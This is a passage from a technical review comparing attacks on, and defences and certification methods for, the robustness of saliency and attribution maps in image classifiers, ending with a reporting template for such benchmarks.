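X-TRADES is an exception to the study's conclusion that plain training is superior. It held the fooling rate to 0.2 per cent and lost less than 4 points of accuracy, but it had been trained against the same kind of attack with the same square. When the attacker instead tried to move the map as far as possible in any direction, its maps moved by 0.040, compared with 0.023 for plain TRADES and 0.329 for the undefended network.

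The attacks were adaptive and well tuned. For each defended network, the researchers ran a new 100-trial search for the best step size and balance between the two parts of the loss, then ran the attack for 500 steps. A preliminary test had shown that attacks on maps need at least 200 steps to converge, while attacks on predictions converge much sooner. The defences were tuned less evenly. The researchers ran ATEX and CRC with their published settings, which were not chosen for Grad-CAM, but tuned the "X-" versions and RAR with searches of 30 or 60 trials.

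For the plain versions, adversarial training moved the maps of clean images about three times as far as the attack could move them afterwards (last two columns). This change may be justified, because a network that has lost 12 points of accuracy probably uses different evidence. Even so, a developer who adopts the defence gets a different model with different maps, rather than protection for the original ones.

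The attack also preserved predictions less well than its name suggests, because it pushed each image towards its true class instead of the class the network had predicted. PGD-AT's accuracy rose from 76.1 per cent on clean images to 95.9 per cent on attacked ones, so the attack changed the predicted class of at least 19.8 per cent of the images. On those images it had to both correct the prediction and manipulate the saliency map, which may have made the attack less effective. A benchmark's attack should push each image towards the network's original prediction.

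Why plain adversarial training works is an open question. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* describes an implicit penalty that might make maps harder to change, but its analysis concerns gradient maps, not Grad-CAM. The defence also protects only against manipulated images. Heo and colleagues fooled an adversarially trained network by changing its weights.

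Training time differs greatly between the methods. An epoch took about 95 seconds with plain adversarial training, 120 with CRC, about 600 with the "X-" versions and 757 with ATEX. The whole study needs roughly 16,320 hours on A100 graphics cards, mostly to tune attacks separately for 435 models. Full adaptive testing can take this much computing, which explains why the study used small images and only one explanation method.

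### Ranking by robustness, accuracy and cost

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, look for a defence that requires less computation. They argue that a large learning rate makes maps more stable because large steps prevent training from settling where the loss curves sharply as the weights change. They prove, under idealised assumptions, that flatter solutions also tend to curve less as the image changes. Attacks on gradient maps exploit this curvature with respect to the image.

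To compute their sensitivity score, they scale both gradient maps to length one and search for the nearby image that maximises the distance between the maps, minus a penalty for changing the network's output. If the output stays the same, the score is $2\sin(\alpha/2)$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the maps. A score of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of 36 degrees, and 0.10 to 6 degrees. Because of the scaling, a method cannot lower its score by producing maps with small values.

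These are the results for ResNet50 on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes. The overall rank also accounts for results for a vision transformer, the amount of computation required and the number of settings to tune.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Sensitivity | Overall rank |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Ordinary | 77 | 0.61 | 5 |
| Smooth activation from the start | 75 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Smooth activation swapped in afterwards | 10 | 0.00 | 4 |
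| Penalty on the input gradient | 84 | 0.11 | 2 |
| Adversarial training | 78 | 0.21 | 3 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79 | 0.30 | 5 |
| Large learning rate | 83 | 0.10 | 1 |

The large learning rate did nearly as well as the gradient penalty on accuracy and about as well on sensitivity, without the penalty's fourfold increase in training time. Adversarial training did not reduce accuracy here, unlike in the Karlsruhe study. The results do not contradict each other because the data, attack strength and training differ, but a loss of accuracy measured in one setting does not transfer to another.

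The network with swapped activations has a perfect robustness score and 10 per cent accuracy, which is chance for ten classes. Mehrpanah and colleagues use it to argue that robustness scores are misleading on their own. Their overall ranking is also misleading, because it adds up ranks and so places this network above the ordinary one. Requiring every entry to reach a minimum accuracy before it is ranked would prevent this.

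Dombrowski and colleagues proposed using the swap only to compute maps. Doing so would not lower the accuracy users see, but the maps would explain a copy of the model that performs at chance.

The attack follows gradients through the probabilities, which change smoothly even in a ReLU network, so it does not replace ReLU with softplus. But it cannot detect the kinks where a ReLU network's logit gradients jump. The ReLU networks in the table may therefore be more sensitive than they appear, whereas the smooth networks have no such kinks. The large gap between ordinary training and the best defences probably reflects a real difference, but the tie at 0.10 between a smooth network and a ReLU network is less certain.

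The gains also depend on the explanation method. For attention maps, which show how much weight a transformer gives each part of its input when processing the others, the gains were often absent and could even become losses.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, also object to ranking defences by stability, because a very stable map may still point to a misleading region. Their training method therefore penalises both changes under attack and the distance between the Grad-CAM map and a mask of the relevant region. The SHAM penalty is the same kind of term but uses a false mask, so the value of this defence depends entirely on where the mask comes from.

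### Guarantees in place of attacks

Certified methods prove a limit for every change to the image up to a given Euclidean length.

*Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* averages maps over points drawn evenly from a ball of radius $r$ around the image. If the image moves by at most $\epsilon$, the ball moves with it, and only the parts of the two balls that do not overlap can change the average. This gives

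$$\cos\big(h(x),h(x')\big)\;\ge\;\frac{\|h(x)\|}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|^2+M^2\,V_U^2/V_S^2}},$$

where $h$ is the averaged map, $M$ an upper limit on the size of any single map, $V_S$ the volume of one ball, and $V_U$ the volume that belongs to only one of the two.

For ImageNet the guaranteed cosine similarity was only 0.17 to 0.30, which allows angles of 73 to 80 degrees between the maps. This guarantee is valid but too loose to distinguish a good method from a poor one, partly because of the number of dimensions. A 224 × 224-pixel photograph has 150,528 values, and in that many dimensions two balls of radius 3.5 share almost no volume even if their centres are only 0.5 apart. The ratio $V_U/V_S$ is then close to 2, its maximum.

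Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify single pixels instead:

1. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times and compute a map of each noisy copy.
2. In each map, label the highest-scoring $K$ per cent of pixels 1 and the rest 0.
3. Certify a pixel as important if its label is 1 with a probability above a threshold $\tau$, and as unimportant if its label is 0 with a probability above $\tau$. Otherwise abstain.

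The certified labels hold for every image perturbation shorter than $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, with $\sigma=0.25$ and $\tau=0.8$, $R$ is 0.25 × 0.84 = 0.21.

The guarantee covers the combined labels from the noisy copies, not the ordinary map that most software displays. It holds with a chosen statistical confidence, because the probabilities come from sampling, and it excludes pixels on which the procedure abstains. It also covers only small changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.21 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 photograph alters each value by about 0.14 on a 0–255 scale, while the attacks described earlier allowed changes of up to 8 per value. The theorem also assumes a fixed model, so it does not protect against manipulated weights.

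Because the procedure needs only the finished maps, it works for any explanation method. Anani and colleagues applied it to twelve methods on five ImageNet networks. They measured the share of certified pixels, whether the certified important pixels fell on the right picture in a grid of pictures, and how much the network's confidence dropped when those pixels were removed. The best balance came from LRP and from RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the output.

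The share of certified pixels is misleading without the other two measures. If a method's maps are pure noise and $K=90$, each pixel has the label 1 in 90 per cent of the copies, so a threshold of 0.8 certifies every pixel as important. With $K=50$, the same threshold certifies none. A benchmark should therefore use $K=50$ or report the share that random maps would achieve.

### A reporting template

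Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution methods, so that readers know the assumptions behind a map, such as its baseline. A robustness benchmark also has to describe the attack and the checks on it. The suggested template below is filled in for the ImageNet part of the SHAM study, using the study's main text.

| Item | SHAM comparison on ImageNet |
|---|---|
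| Attacker | A developer who can retrain the network |
| Networks | DenseNet-121, ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, all pretrained |
| Manipulation | One epoch of fine-tuning towards a false map; learning rate and loss weights not stated for ImageNet |
| Target | Ring of 28 lit cells on a 7 × 7 grid, the same for every image |
| Runs per network | One |
| Method attacked | The ordinary single-class map |
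| Adaptive attacks on the other methods | None |
| Class and score explained | True class; a logit or a difference between logits, depending on the method |
| Test images | 5,000 validation images, five per class |
| Accuracy before and after | Not reported |
| Prediction agreement | Not reported |
| Control model | None |
| Independently trained networks | None |
| Measure of change | Mean squared error of maps scaled from 0 to 1, with standard deviations |
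| Chance level and ceiling | Not reported |
| Distance from the target | Example maps only |
| Realism of the resulting maps | Entropy of the target only |
| Test for a change of evidence | None; the study rejects insertion and deletion |
| Faithfulness before the attack | Not measured |
| Computing cost | Five hours per network on one RTX A6000 |
| Lowest score | MeanDiffGradCAM++ on DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ on Inception-v3, LSEDiffGradCAM on ConvNeXt-Tiny |
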